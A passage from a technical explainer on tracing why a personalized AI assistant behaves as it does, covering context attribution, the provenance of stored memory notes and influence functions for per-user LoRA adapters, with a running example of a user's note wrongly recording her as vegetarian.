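Removing text from the context doesn't remove the same information from the weights. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured how this affects ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other attribution methods. They fine-tuned three open models with LoRA on cybersecurity texts, then gave each model multiple-choice questions along with six passages, three from the training texts and three the model hadn't seen.

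After the fine-tuning, scores from the three methods that rely on the answer's probability shifted downwards, and the passage rankings changed too. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings. Fine-tuning may have altered the models in other ways, so the overlap in knowledge may not explain all of these changes. When the methods were adapted to guess whether each passage's information was already in the weights, the best guesses were right 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

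If a model would give the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly describes the effect of removing it. The score does not show that the information in the passage was irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful, but whether they are depends on the question they are used to answer.

The finding matters for an assistant that has both notes and a per-user adapter. If the adapter's training data included months of vegetarian-only suggestions to Mara, the adapter and the note could duplicate each other, as the chat and the note did. Removing the note might then lower the count only from 18 to 15, and ContextCite might give the note a score near zero. Yet with the adapter detached, the note could produce nearly the whole preference.

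The remedy is to treat the adapter as one more item in the removal test. An engineer would run the requests with the note and the adapter, with each alone, and with neither, then calculate the shares and the interaction as before. The result for the note alone should be interpreted carefully, because training may have changed how the model responds to notes, and detaching the adapter also undoes that change. If the preference remains when every note is removed but disappears when the adapter is detached, deleting notes won't fix it, and the auditor has to look for the cause among the training examples.

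## Tracing a stored note back to its conversations

If the vegetarian-only lists stop when an engineer removes the note "Mara is vegetarian", the note is a cause of the preference. The assistant wrote that note after something Mara said, and the engineer still has to find out what she said. This is easy if the system kept the note's *lineage*, the record linking it through its edits and merges to the original conversations.

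### From a remark about her sister to a claim about Mara

Suppose that on 14 March Mara wrote, "My sister is coming this weekend and she is vegetarian. Can you suggest three dinners?" The assistant suggested three, and Mara replied, "Great, more vegetarian dinners like the second one, please." The assistant then saved the note "Mara is vegetarian".

Her second message triggered the write, but "vegetarian" came from the first, where it described her sister. The model dropped "my sister" when it condensed the two messages. Later processing could hide the mistake further. A merge with another note might produce "Mara is vegetarian and likes quick dinners", and a summary might then describe her as "a vegetarian who cycles to work".

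| Step | What the system should record | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| A message triggers a write | The message, the chat, the time, and whether Mara asked for the note | The way back to 14 March |
| The model paraphrases or infers | The exact words it relied on, who said them and about whom, and the model version | The evidence that the vegetarian was her sister |
| The system merges two notes | Both old notes and their sources | Which half of the new note came from which chat |
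| The system rewrites a summary | Every earlier version, with sources for each clause | The wording that shaped past answers, and where it came from |

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a similar record for every memory write, along with a confidence level. They also advise keeping raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions separate. "Mara is vegetarian" is an inference, and if it had been labeled as one, the engineer would have had reason to doubt it. Without such a record, anyone checking the note later can examine only its text, which shows no sign of an error.

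### Errors in writing notes

Mistakes like this are common in tests. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) generated long conversations for 20 invented users and, after each session, checked memory systems' notes against an answer key of about 15,000 facts worth storing. None of the five systems whose notes they could inspect scored above 62% for accuracy. In one example, a user explained that a new fascination with parrots had made them reconsider their earlier dislike, but the system stored the note "Dislikes parrots". The conversations also contained planted false statements by the assistant, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower.

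*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether note-writing loses track of who said something. The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a claim directly. In the other, the claim comes from elsewhere, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. They ran seven note-writing methods on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave claims of the second kind more authority than their source justified. The remaining combination avoided this error by storing none of those claims.

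On average, the methods kept 26.0% of the claims that the user hadn't made or adopted, and dropped the qualification from about two thirds of those. When the researchers required the model to keep the claim, it got 55.8% of cases wrong. When they also told it to preserve who made the claim, any uncertainty and any endorsement, the error rate fell to 9.9%, and the model kept almost as many claims as before.

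Mara's case is slightly different because she was the speaker, but the model got the subject wrong. A "source: user" label on her note would be correct and wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the system also needs to record whom a statement is about.

### Merging and rewriting

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) observes that in a store without source labels, "A merged entry looks like a fresh note." In the paper's labelled version, a merged note keeps all the sources of its parts and takes their lowest trust level and earliest expiry date. If "Mara is vegetarian and likes quick dinners" were merged from two chats, the note would point to both, and an investigator could read them to find the source of the claim about her diet.

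Before merging notes, a system has to decide which ones concern the same thing. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (Deng and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies stores that give each changeable fact a key, such as a colleague's name plus "meeting time". A new value with the same key replaces the old one, which stays on file as history. A missed match leaves the outdated value active beside the new one, while a false match replaces a note about something else.

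The researchers deliberately introduced both errors. When the system missed 20% of matches, 37.0% of the contexts contained an outdated value. When it made false matches at the same rate, 22.5% of requests lost the current value. In Mara's store, a false match might file her sister's diet under Mara's own and replace a correct note such as "Mara eats everything". The active notes alone would not show that the correct one had existed.

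Keys are hard to assign in open conversation. On LongMemEval, models had to choose the keys themselves and found at most 6.2% of the matches they should have.

A system that rewrites its memory summaries needs to record a source for each clause. Users on some plans can recover old wording from OpenAI's version history for saved memories, but OpenAI's help page doesn't describe any link from a sentence in the newer memory summary to the chats behind it.

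Links from a note to its source conversations can last through repeated updates. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves this for a design in which every stored state cites extracted facts and every fact points to an archived observation. Following the pointers recovers exactly the recorded sources, even after additions and replacements, provided the archive still holds them. The proof does not show that the recorded sources are correct. If the model cited the wrong message when it wrote a note, the pointer will lead to that wrong message.

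### A study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on notes in a real product. Eighty people donated their ChatGPT histories, which they had obtained under the GDPR, the European data-protection law that gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

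ChatGPT saved memories by calling an internal tool named "bio", and each successful write left a confirmation in the chat record. The researchers searched for these confirmations and followed each one's "parent" field back to the assistant's message to the tool, which contained the text of the note, and then to the user's message just before it. This produced 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 users. The exported records were therefore enough to link memories to conversations, although OpenAI had described the two as not linked.

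Mara could request her own data and look for the same confirmation. She might not find one if a background process wrote the note outside a chat, as in ChatGPT's newer system. If she had deleted the March chat, the note could remain without the record of its origin.

The study found that ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", which appeared in 84 messages. This search would miss "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian" and could count "how do I save money?" as a request. The terms listed in the paper are also in English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of requested notes could therefore be well above 4%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that ChatGPT created most notes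 without being asked.

### How well the notes matched what users said

The researchers then compared each note with four increasingly large bodies of text. Their simplest measure was the share of the note's words that appeared there:

match rate = words in the note that also appear in the text / all words in the note

They also had GPT-4o rate how well the text supported the note, on this scale:

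- 5: directly stated
- 4: paraphrased or summarized
- 3: logically inferred
- 2: weakly supported
- 1: unsupported or contradicted

| Text compared with the note | Average match rate | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| The triggering message | 47% | 3.4 |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the chat | 63% | 4.11 |
| The same, plus earlier notes from that chat | 70% | 4.11 |
| The user's full history, including notes from earlier chats | 84% | 4.25 |

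The paper defines its 84% figure as an average share of words, although its summary describes it as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said. The text used for comparison also included notes that ChatGPT had written itself, so a wrong note could help a later one count as grounded.

A word match can establish little, because even a false note can match fully. Only one of the three words in the false note "Mara is vegetarian" appears in the message that triggered it, a match rate of 33%. Including her earlier message about her sister, which contains "is", raises the rate to 67%. If any previous note mentions Mara by name, the rate reaches 100%.

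The support ratings are more informative because the judge can take meaning into account. With the full history, 77% of notes scored 4 or 5, 14% scored 3, 5% scored 2 and 4% scored 1. Some low scores were unfair because the note drew on an uploaded file that the judge couldn't see. Others were deserved because the note inferred more than the user had said. In a case close to Mara's, one user asked, "Give me bands like Nirvana," and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana."

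Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings, ten at each score, and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time on average. This suggests GPT-4o applied the scale sensibly, but the sample is too small to give precise error rates.

Even a score of 5 doesn't identify the message that caused a note. If Mara had discussed vegetarian food in five chats, all five might support the note equally well. The "parent" link narrows this down, because a message sent after the note was written can't have caused it. But the model could also read everything earlier in that chat, along with any earlier notes in its context, so the link shows when the note was written but not which text the model relied on. A well-supported note can also be false. *Eywa* (2026), a memory design that records sources, points out that a user may have been sarcastic or wrong.

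### Designs that keep the lineage

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, propose a store called MEMIR that separates three kinds of text. Spans are verbatim pieces of conversation. Cues, such as names and dates, help the search. Claims are statements that a model writes from the conversation, and only claims count as facts. Every cue or claim *x* must keep a link to at least one span:

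∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*

Here sup(*x*) is the set of spans that support *x*, and *S* is the set of all spans. When a search finds a span or a cue, the system looks up the claims linked to it and gives the model those claims with their evidence. If Mara's assistant had worked this way, its context might have included "Mara is vegetarian" next to "My sister is coming this weekend and she is vegetarian", and the model could have noticed the conflict. The rule requires a link but can't guarantee that the linked span supports the claim.

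MEMIR scored 48.26 on BEAM-100K, a test of memory over long conversations, against 40.68 for the next-best system. On LoCoMo, with GPT-4.1 mini, it answered 89.5% of single-fact questions correctly according to a model judge, against 87.4% for the runner-up. On questions that required combining facts, it scored 70.2%, lower than several other systems, the best of which scored 74.8%.

*Agent Zero Memory* stores every item with its origin (for example, dialogue or inference), a creation time that can't change, and a pointer to the evidence. The pointer may pass through intermediate summaries, but it must end at a raw conversation or file. New events don't overwrite old ones, so a correction leaves the earlier belief on record. In its criticism of other designs, the paper claims that Memobase deletes the original messages after processing them and that Mastra's memory leaves no trail back to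 the source once it has rewritten its log.

The system answered 95.60% of questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, slightly above the best published results listed for comparison (94.87% and 92.50%).

The results for both designs measure question answering. A system could answer correctly while its pointers led to the wrong messages, or answer badly even with perfect pointers. Chen and colleagues similarly point out in *HaluMem* that a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which stage of the memory system failed. Neither design's paper reports a direct test of lineage, which would start with notes of known origin, merge and rewrite them several times, and count how often the pointers still led to the right messages.

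Zhan and colleagues come somewhat closer. In a separate experiment, a model chose the message that mainly supported each new note, and the system stored a label based on who had sent that message. The labels reduced the rate of unauthorized actions by agents from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. The model's choices were evidently accurate enough to identify the kind of speaker, which is easier than identifying the exact message.

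### When nobody recorded the lineage

If the chain wasn't recorded, an investigator can try to reconstruct it from the transcript. An ordinary attribution method scores everything the model had read in a single pass and tends to stop at the nearest restatement. *Tokengeist* gives an example in which an airline's customer service assistant promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The single pass attributes the promise to the message just before it, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance. But the promise depended on the assistant's earlier decision about eligibility, which had combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record.

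Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the attribution at each step:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the chosen words, and give each turn of the conversation the score of its best sentence.
2. Select the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at any turn written by the user or supplied as a system instruction. From a tool's result, go to the assistant's request for it. From an assistant's turn, start again at step 1, with that whole turn as the text to explain.
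4. Stop after eight links, and discard any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest one from the same turn.

The researchers tested this on 3,970 passages from 685 conversations with AI agents, using four open models to compute the scores. With scores based on average attention, a single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset. The recursive version found 82% to 94%. It was less reliable at identifying individual links between turns, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed and false links) of 50% to 73%.

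The repetition matters more than the scoring method for finding original sources. With plain text similarity, which doesn't use the model's internal signals, repetition raised the share from 58.5% to 80.7% on one dataset and from 39.8% to 76.5% on the other. ContextCite also worked as a scorer, but took 23 to 70 seconds per passage, compared with about one second for attention.

These figures measure agreement with an answer key that language models wrote and people partly checked. The key marks turns that contain the necessary information, which may not be the turns that influenced the original model. For one of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 produced the transcripts but other models computed the scores, so the traces depend on how the scoring models process the text. The method can therefore be used on a closed product, but it produces only a list of likely sources.

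The researchers didn't test memory that carries over between conversations. If the software places Mara's notes in a system instruction, a trace from her restaurant list would stop at "Mara is vegetarian". An engineer would have to start a second trace in the March chat, from the assistant's request to save the note. That request is an assistant turn, so the method should be able to trace it to Mara's two messages.

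The engineer could then test those messages by rerunning the note-writing step, ideally with the model version that wrote the note. One set of runs would use the original chat, and another would change "she is vegetarian" to "she is vegan" and edit Mara's follow-up request to match. If the model now writes "Mara is vegan", the note's content came from those messages. Changing one message at a time would help separate their effects. If the model keeps writing "Mara is vegetarian" whatever the chat contains, the engineer should look for an older note already in the context.

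## Computing influence scores for a model trained on one user

Suppose Mara's assistant still gives short answers when it has no notes about her, but gives longer ones when an engineer detaches her per-user adapter. The engineer must then look for the cause among the adapter's training examples. They can retrain the adapter without one example, or use an *influence function*, a formula that estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight.

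Assume that each training example consists of one of Mara's requests and the answer she kept, including any cuts she made to it. (Her ratings would need a different loss, and they also affect which answers she sees later.)

The engineer needs a number that represents brevity. A word count won't do, because the formula requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the adapter's weights. One substitute is to write a short and a long answer to each of twenty test requests and compare their probabilities:

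φ = average of [ log *P*(short answer | request) − log *P*(long answer | request) ]

A higher φ means the short answers have become relatively more probable. If detaching the adapter makes real answers much longer but barely changes φ, the engineer has picked poor examples and should write new ones.

### Changing the importance of one example

Each training example *i* has an importance *w*<sub>*i*</sub> that multiplies its loss. Ordinary training sets every importance to 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. The *gradient* of a loss is a list of slopes, one per adapter weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The *Hessian* is a square table of how each slope changes as each weight changes, so it measures how sharply the loss curves.

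Suppose training has found the weights θ with the lowest total loss. No small move can reduce the total any further, so the gradients *g*<sub>*i*</sub> of the individual examples cancel out:

Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(θ) = 0

Now raise the importance of example *j* from 1 to 1 + ε. The gradients no longer cancel, and the minimum moves by a small amount δ. Moving the weights by δ changes the sum above by about *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian of the total loss. At the new minimum,

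*H*δ + ε*g*<sub>*j*</sub> = 0, so δ = −ε*H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>*j*</sub>

Removing the example means setting ε to −1. The resulting change in φ is then approximately

φ without example *j* − φ with it ≈ ∇φ · *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*<sub>*j*</sub>

- ∇φ is the gradient of φ, or how much the measured behaviour responds to each weight.
- *H*<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the Hessian. It converts a push on the weights into the distance they move before the other examples' losses balance the push.
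- *g*<sub>*j*</sub> is the gradient of example *j*'s own loss at the trained weights.

If the result is negative, φ would be lower without the example, so the example was making short answers more likely.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) expresses the same idea as a first-order expansion in all the importances at once, so the predicted effects of several examples add up. As in the removal tests, though, two edits that taught the model the same thing can both get low scores.

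### A model with one weight

A small example shows how accurate the formula is. The model is a single number θ, and the training examples are 2, 3, 3 and 8. The loss for a value *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², so the total loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4.

The gradient for a value *x* is θ − *x*, which for the 8 is −4. Each example's loss has a curvature of 1, so *H* is 4. If φ is θ itself, ∇φ is 1, and the estimated effect of dropping the 8 is

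1 × ¼ × (−4) = −1

The formula therefore predicts a new mean of 3. Refitting to the remaining values gives (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or 2.67. The predicted change is a quarter smaller than the actual change because the formula divides by the curvature of four examples when only three remain.

With *n* values whose mean is *m*, dropping *x* changes the mean by (*m* − *x*)/(*n* − 1), and the formula predicts (*m* − *x*)/*n*. The table keeps the mean at 4 and drops an 8 from longer and longer lists:

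| Values in the list | Predicted mean | Refitted mean | Gap | Share of the change missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.6667 | 0.3333 | 25% |
| 40 | 3.9 | 3.8974 | 0.0026 | 2.5% |
| 400 | 3.99 | 3.989975 | 0.000025 | 0.25% |

This error is small when the engineer drops a single example, even from a fairly short history. It is larger when she drops a group, because removing *k* of *n* values makes the estimate too small by a fraction *k*/*n*. If Mara's history has 40 examples and she shortened the answer in ten of them, the predicted effect of dropping all ten is 25% too small, as it was with four numbers. An engineer would rarely need to test the removal of a quarter of a large company's training data, but one user's preference could easily come from a quarter of a short history.

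The formula is also less accurate for real adapters because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and the curvature of a neural network's loss changes as the weights move. Ilyas and Engstrom note that the formula is nearly exact for models such as linear regression, whose loss has a single bowl shape, and much less reliable for deep networks.

### Approximating the Hessian

Sui and colleagues described an adapter with 4.19 million parameters. Its Hessian would have about 17.6 trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take 70 terabytes for one user, even before inverting the matrix. Practical methods therefore replace the Hessian with something smaller.

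*Gradient similarity* leaves it out and scores an example by the dot product ∇φ · *g*<sub>*j*</sub>. This works because one plain training step on example *j* moves the weights by −η*g*<sub>*j*</sub>, which changes φ by about −η∇φ · *g*<sub>*j*</sub>. The TracIn method adds up these products over several checkpoints saved during training.

Leaving out the curvature can change which example ranks first. Suppose the model has two weights, and the total loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. φ has a slope of 1 in both. Example A has a gradient of 10 along the first weight only, and example B has a gradient of 1 along the second only. Gradient similarity scores A at 10 and B at 1. With the Hessian, A scores 10/100, or 0.1, and B still scores 1. The loss on the other examples rises sharply when the first weight changes, so removing A barely moves it.

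DataInf, a method from 2024 designed for models fine-tuned with LoRA, keeps some of the curvature. It builds an approximate Hessian for each layer from the examples' own gradients. A single example's contribution has an inverse that fits in one line:

(*g*<sub>*i*</sub>*g*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup> + λ*I*)<sup>−1</sup>*v* = (1/λ) [ *v* − *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*<sub>*i*</sub> · *v*) / (λ + ‖*g*<sub>*i*</sub>‖²) ]

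Here *v* is any gradient, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. DataInf averages these inverses, whereas the correct calculation inverts the average. For curvatures of 1 and 3, the average of the inverses is 0.67, while the inverse of the average is 0.5. The approximation tends to be better when each layer has few trainable weights, so it suits adapters.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. For each token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. EK-FAC summarizes the inputs in one matrix and the output gradients in another, combines the two into an approximate Hessian, and then corrects its eigenvalues. For an 8-by-4,096 LoRA matrix, the full Hessian has about 1.07 billion entries, while the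 two summary matrices have 16.8 million in total. The method ignores interactions between layers.

The constant λ, called damping, matters when the history is short. With thirty-six examples, the loss is nearly flat along most of an adapter's millions of directions, and inverting a curvature near zero produces enormous scores. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, sets the damping for EK-FAC to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. A different choice could reorder the examples, so an auditor should try several values and report whether the highest-ranked examples change.

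*Gradient compression* reduces the size of the gradients. One way is to multiply each gradient by the same random matrix, which gives a much shorter list of numbers and approximately preserves dot products. Another is to keep a random subset of the entries. Liu and colleagues did this with AdamW-influence, a method that accounts for AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models. AdamW scales each weight's step separately, using running averages of past gradients, so a random matrix that mixes the weights together would make the calculation invalid. On GPT-2, a small language model, ten subsets of 512 entries per layer took 10 seconds and gave a correlation of 0.68 with the results of retraining. Using 8,192 entries took 28 seconds and gave 0.76, while full gradients took 1,137 seconds and gave 0.85.

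An engineer working with one user's adapter may not need to compress the gradients. At four bytes per number, a gradient for 4.19 million parameters takes about 17 megabytes, so 400 of them fit in 7 gigabytes.

### Differentiating through the training run

The formulas so far treat the trained adapter as the minimum of its total loss. But the adapter is the result of a particular sequence of training steps, and their order can affect what it learns.

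Suppose the earlier one-number model starts at 0 and each step moves it halfway towards the next value. If it trains on 2 and then 8, it goes to 1 and then to 4.5. The 8 contributes 4 of that. The 2 contributes 1 at first, but the second step halves its contribution to 0.5. In the opposite order, the model goes to 4 and then to 3, and the 8 contributes only 2. A method that uses only the final model and the list of examples can't recover this difference.

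MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, calculates such contributions for a whole training run. It works backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of φ with respect to the final weights.
2. Reload the state of the training run just before the last step, and the examples used in that step.
3. Calculate how much the importance of each of those examples affected φ through that step, and add the result to the example's score.
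4. Convert the gradient into one for the earlier state, and repeat until the start of training.

The resulting slopes are exact and don't rely on an approximate Hessian. The predicted effect of removing an example is still approximate, because it is calculated by holding the slope constant as the example's importance falls from 1 to 0.

This only works if the training run is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles the effect on φ. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. To fix this in their language-model experiments, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant inside a square root in the training algorithm. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data used in those steps gets no scores. With only one user's data, those steps could use up the whole run, since a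 history of 36 records, used three times each with one record per step, gives only 108 steps.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually judge these methods by the *linear datamodeling score*, which compares predictions with actual retraining:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each missing the same share, such as 1%.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and measure its output on a test question.
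3. Predict the same outputs from the influence scores, by adding up the scores of the missing examples.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measurements, which compares only their order, and average it over the test questions.

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

A method can rank the effects of removals correctly but get their sizes wrong. Removing each of the four numbers in turn gives predicted means of 4.5, 4.25, 4.25 and 3, and refitted means of 4.67, 4.33, 4.33 and 2.67. The correlation is 1, although every predicted change is a quarter too small. The score also averages over random groups, so a method could score well and still misjudge the one edit Mara cares about.

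In their most relevant test, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model, with LoRA on roughly 300,000 instruction examples. When they removed 1% of the data, MAGIC scored 0.97, and two older methods, EK-FAC and TRAK (which relies on compressed gradients), did no better than guessing. On an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best older method scored 0.25. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. The scores fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, which fits the error for groups in the one-number model.

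To explain one output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That one calculation scores every training example. The compute becomes a problem when explaining hundreds of answers separately, since each one needs its own pass back through training.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce that cost. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can explain any weighted combination of outputs as easily as a single output. They measure a limited number of combinations and estimate each output's scores from them, which also takes one forward pass per combination. Their test used a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages, and 500 outputs to explain. They retrained it 300 times for each share of data removed:

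| Method | Backward passes | Score with 1% removed |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.545 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.393 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.434 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.298 |

SPELL and MAGE are the paper's two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE reproduces the full table of scores with less total error, but does so by concentrating on the outputs that respond most to the training data. SPELL treats the outputs more equally, so it has a higher average correlation. Both methods greatly reduce computation but lose a lot of accuracy.

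Mara's φ is already an average over twenty requests, and the slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so one MAGIC calculation gives exact slopes for the set as a whole without the shortcut. The engineer would need more passes only to find out why one request got a much shorter answer than the rest.

### Training again without one example

*Leave-one-out retraining* is the direct test that influence functions approximate. The engineer retrains the adapter without one example and measures how much φ changes. They can also generate new answers and count the words instead of measuring φ.

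The retraining has to match the original in everything else. Training involves random choices, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples, and different choices produce different adapters even from the same data. Reusing the original choices shows how this particular adapter would have turned out. To estimate the example's effect on adapters trained on Mara's history in general, the results can be averaged over several sets of choices, but this takes several times as much computation.

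If each step uses one example, removing an example leaves an empty step, which the engineer also has to decide how to handle. Skipping the step can shift the learning rates of all later steps. Keeping it and setting its loss to zero avoids this, and is the change whose effect MAGIC predicts.

Liu and colleagues tested several methods against this kind of retraining. They trained three language models on 512 short passages for 16 steps, a data set about as small as one user's history. They then repeated the training 50 times, each time without a different passage, and measured the effects on 64 test passages. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects, with the time to compute all the scores for the 64 test passages:

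| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 (19 min) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 min) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (103 s) | 0.63 (170 s) |
| EK-FAC, full tables | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (7 min) | 0.40 (57 min) |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.70 (15 s) | 0.42 (50 s) | 0.30 (126 s) |

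MAGIC's 0.83 isn't comparable to its 0.97 on Gemma, because the 0.83 comes from removing one passage, which has a much smaller effect than removing thousands of examples at once. The researchers needed high-precision arithmetic to measure such small effects. They also trained every weight in each model. An adapter has far fewer trainable weights, so memory should be less of an obstacle, and Ilyas and Engstrom ran MAGIC with LoRA on a 2-billion-parameter model.

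For a model with 7 billion parameters, the best method that fits on one large GPU has a correlation of 0.63, so its top-ranked example is a plausible cause but may not be the real one.

### When retraining is affordable

A user's adapter is much smaller than a large shared model, which nobody retrains once for each training example. Published training times make it possible to estimate how long retraining the adapter this way would take.

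In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on an iPhone 17 Pro. The adapters changed two matrices in each of the model's 36 blocks, and training went through each history three times. Training time was almost exactly proportional to the amount of text, at about 0.011 seconds per token. A typical history from a movie-tagging task had 36 records and took about three minutes. Histories of product reviews, chosen from the longest in their data set, had 405 to 987 records and took from under two hours to more than seven.

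*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 20.44 seconds to train one user's LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model on a server with eight A100 GPUs. These adapters also had a rank of 8 and changed the same two kinds of matrix, so each had about 2.5 million parameters, based on the model's published dimensions.

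Leaving out each of *n* records in turn takes *n* training runs:

| History | One run on the phone | All runs on the phone | All runs on the server, at 20.44 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 records | 3 minutes | 1.8 hours | 12 minutes |
| 405 records | 1.9 hours | 32 days | 2.3 hours |
| 987 records | 7.2 hours | 298 days | 5.6 hours |

The server figures for the longer histories are probably too low, because 20.44 seconds is an average over users with different amounts of history. But even if each run on a 405-record history took ten times as long, the whole test would take about a day. Total time grows with the square of the history's length, because doubling the history doubles both the number of runs and the time per run.

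A company with a server can usually retrain once for each record, leaving that record out, to answer a single complaint or lawsuit, but it couldn't do this routinely for millions of users. On a phone, the full test is practical only for short histories. Geyko and colleagues report that training one adapter on the 405-record history uses about half a battery charge, so the full test would use roughly 190 charges.

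An engineer can avoid most of the 405 retraining runs by combining the methods. One MAGIC calculation for the 405-record history should take as long as three to five training runs. The engineer could then retrain without each of the ten highest-scoring examples and once without all ten, for a total of eleven runs. The joint run is needed because some of the ten may duplicate one another, as the note and the chat did. Grouping the history by conversation or subject and leaving out one group at a time also reduces the number of runs, and it doesn't depend on the scores being right.

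The way people build training examples complicates influence scores. In Geyko and colleagues' set-up, each example's prompt contains up to four of the user's earlier records, chosen by a keyword search. A record can therefore be what the model is trained to produce in one example and background in several others. Giving that first example zero weight leaves the record in the other prompts. If Mara wants to know what would have happened without an interaction, the engineer has to rebuild those prompts too, and ordinary influence scores don't cover that change.

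### What to save during training

Most of these calculations are impossible if the company kept only the finished adapter. What it needs to have saved depends on the method:

| Method | What it needs besides the finished adapter and the exact training examples |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, DataInf or EK-FAC | The exact base model |
| TracIn | The base model and copies of the adapter from several points in training |
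| AdamW-influence | The base model, the order of the examples, and AdamW's running averages at each step |
| MAGIC | The base model, the starting adapter, the order of the examples, all settings, and enough saved states to go back through training |
| Leave-one-out retraining | The base model, the starting adapter, the order of the examples and all settings |

The exact base model includes any changes made before training on the user's own data. Geyko and colleagues, for example, first trained an adapter on many users' data to teach the model the task, then merged it into the base model. The exact examples include any earlier records the software put into each prompt.

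Saving every intermediate state is feasible for one user but impractical for a hundred million. With 4.19 million parameters, the adapter and AdamW's two running averages take about 50 megabytes at each step, so the 1,215 steps of a 405-record run would take 61 gigabytes. A company could instead save the starting point, the order of the records and the settings, which take very little space, and repeat the run when someone asks. This works only if the repeated run gives the same adapter, so an engineer should compare the new adapter with the one Mara used before trusting any score from the repeated run.

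Liu and colleagues' library can also record each example's gradient while ordinary training code runs. It labels each gradient with an identifier computed from the example's content, so an investigator can find it later even though training shuffled the examples. Saved gradients are sensitive because, as Geyko and colleagues note, researchers have reconstructed private training data from gradients in earlier work. A company that deletes Mara's conversations should therefore delete the gradients computed from them too. After that, nobody can compute scores for those examples or retrain the model with them left out.

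### Adapters generated by another network

All of this assumes that somebody trained the adapter on Mara's history. Tan and colleagues' main contribution is a way to avoid that. They train a *hypernetwork*, a neural network whose output is the weights of another model, on data from many users. For a new user, it produces an adapter in 0.57 seconds, without any training on that person:

1. A language model writes a summary of the user's history.
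2. The software adds the past records most relevant to the current request.
3. A separate model converts this profile into a vector.
4. The hypernetwork turns the vector into the two LoRA matrices for each place in the model that the adapter changes.

Mara's messages are then inputs to the hypernetwork, and none of them has a training loss. Her edit therefore has no gradient *g*<sub>*j*</sub> and no importance to reduce from 1 to 0, so the influence function can't compute a score for it. The hypernetwork's training examples come from other people. An influence function could estimate which of those examples made a profile like Mara's produce short answers. This is worth estimating because part of the preference attributed to Mara may come from how similar users behaved.

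To trace the user's own interactions, an engineer should return to removal tests: delete one conversation from the history, have the summary rewritten, generate a new adapter and repeat the requests. At 0.57 seconds per adapter, 405 removals would take about four minutes, plus any time for rewriting the summaries and generating answers. The engineer also has to generate a new adapter for each test request, because the profile includes records chosen for that request and the adapter can change with them.

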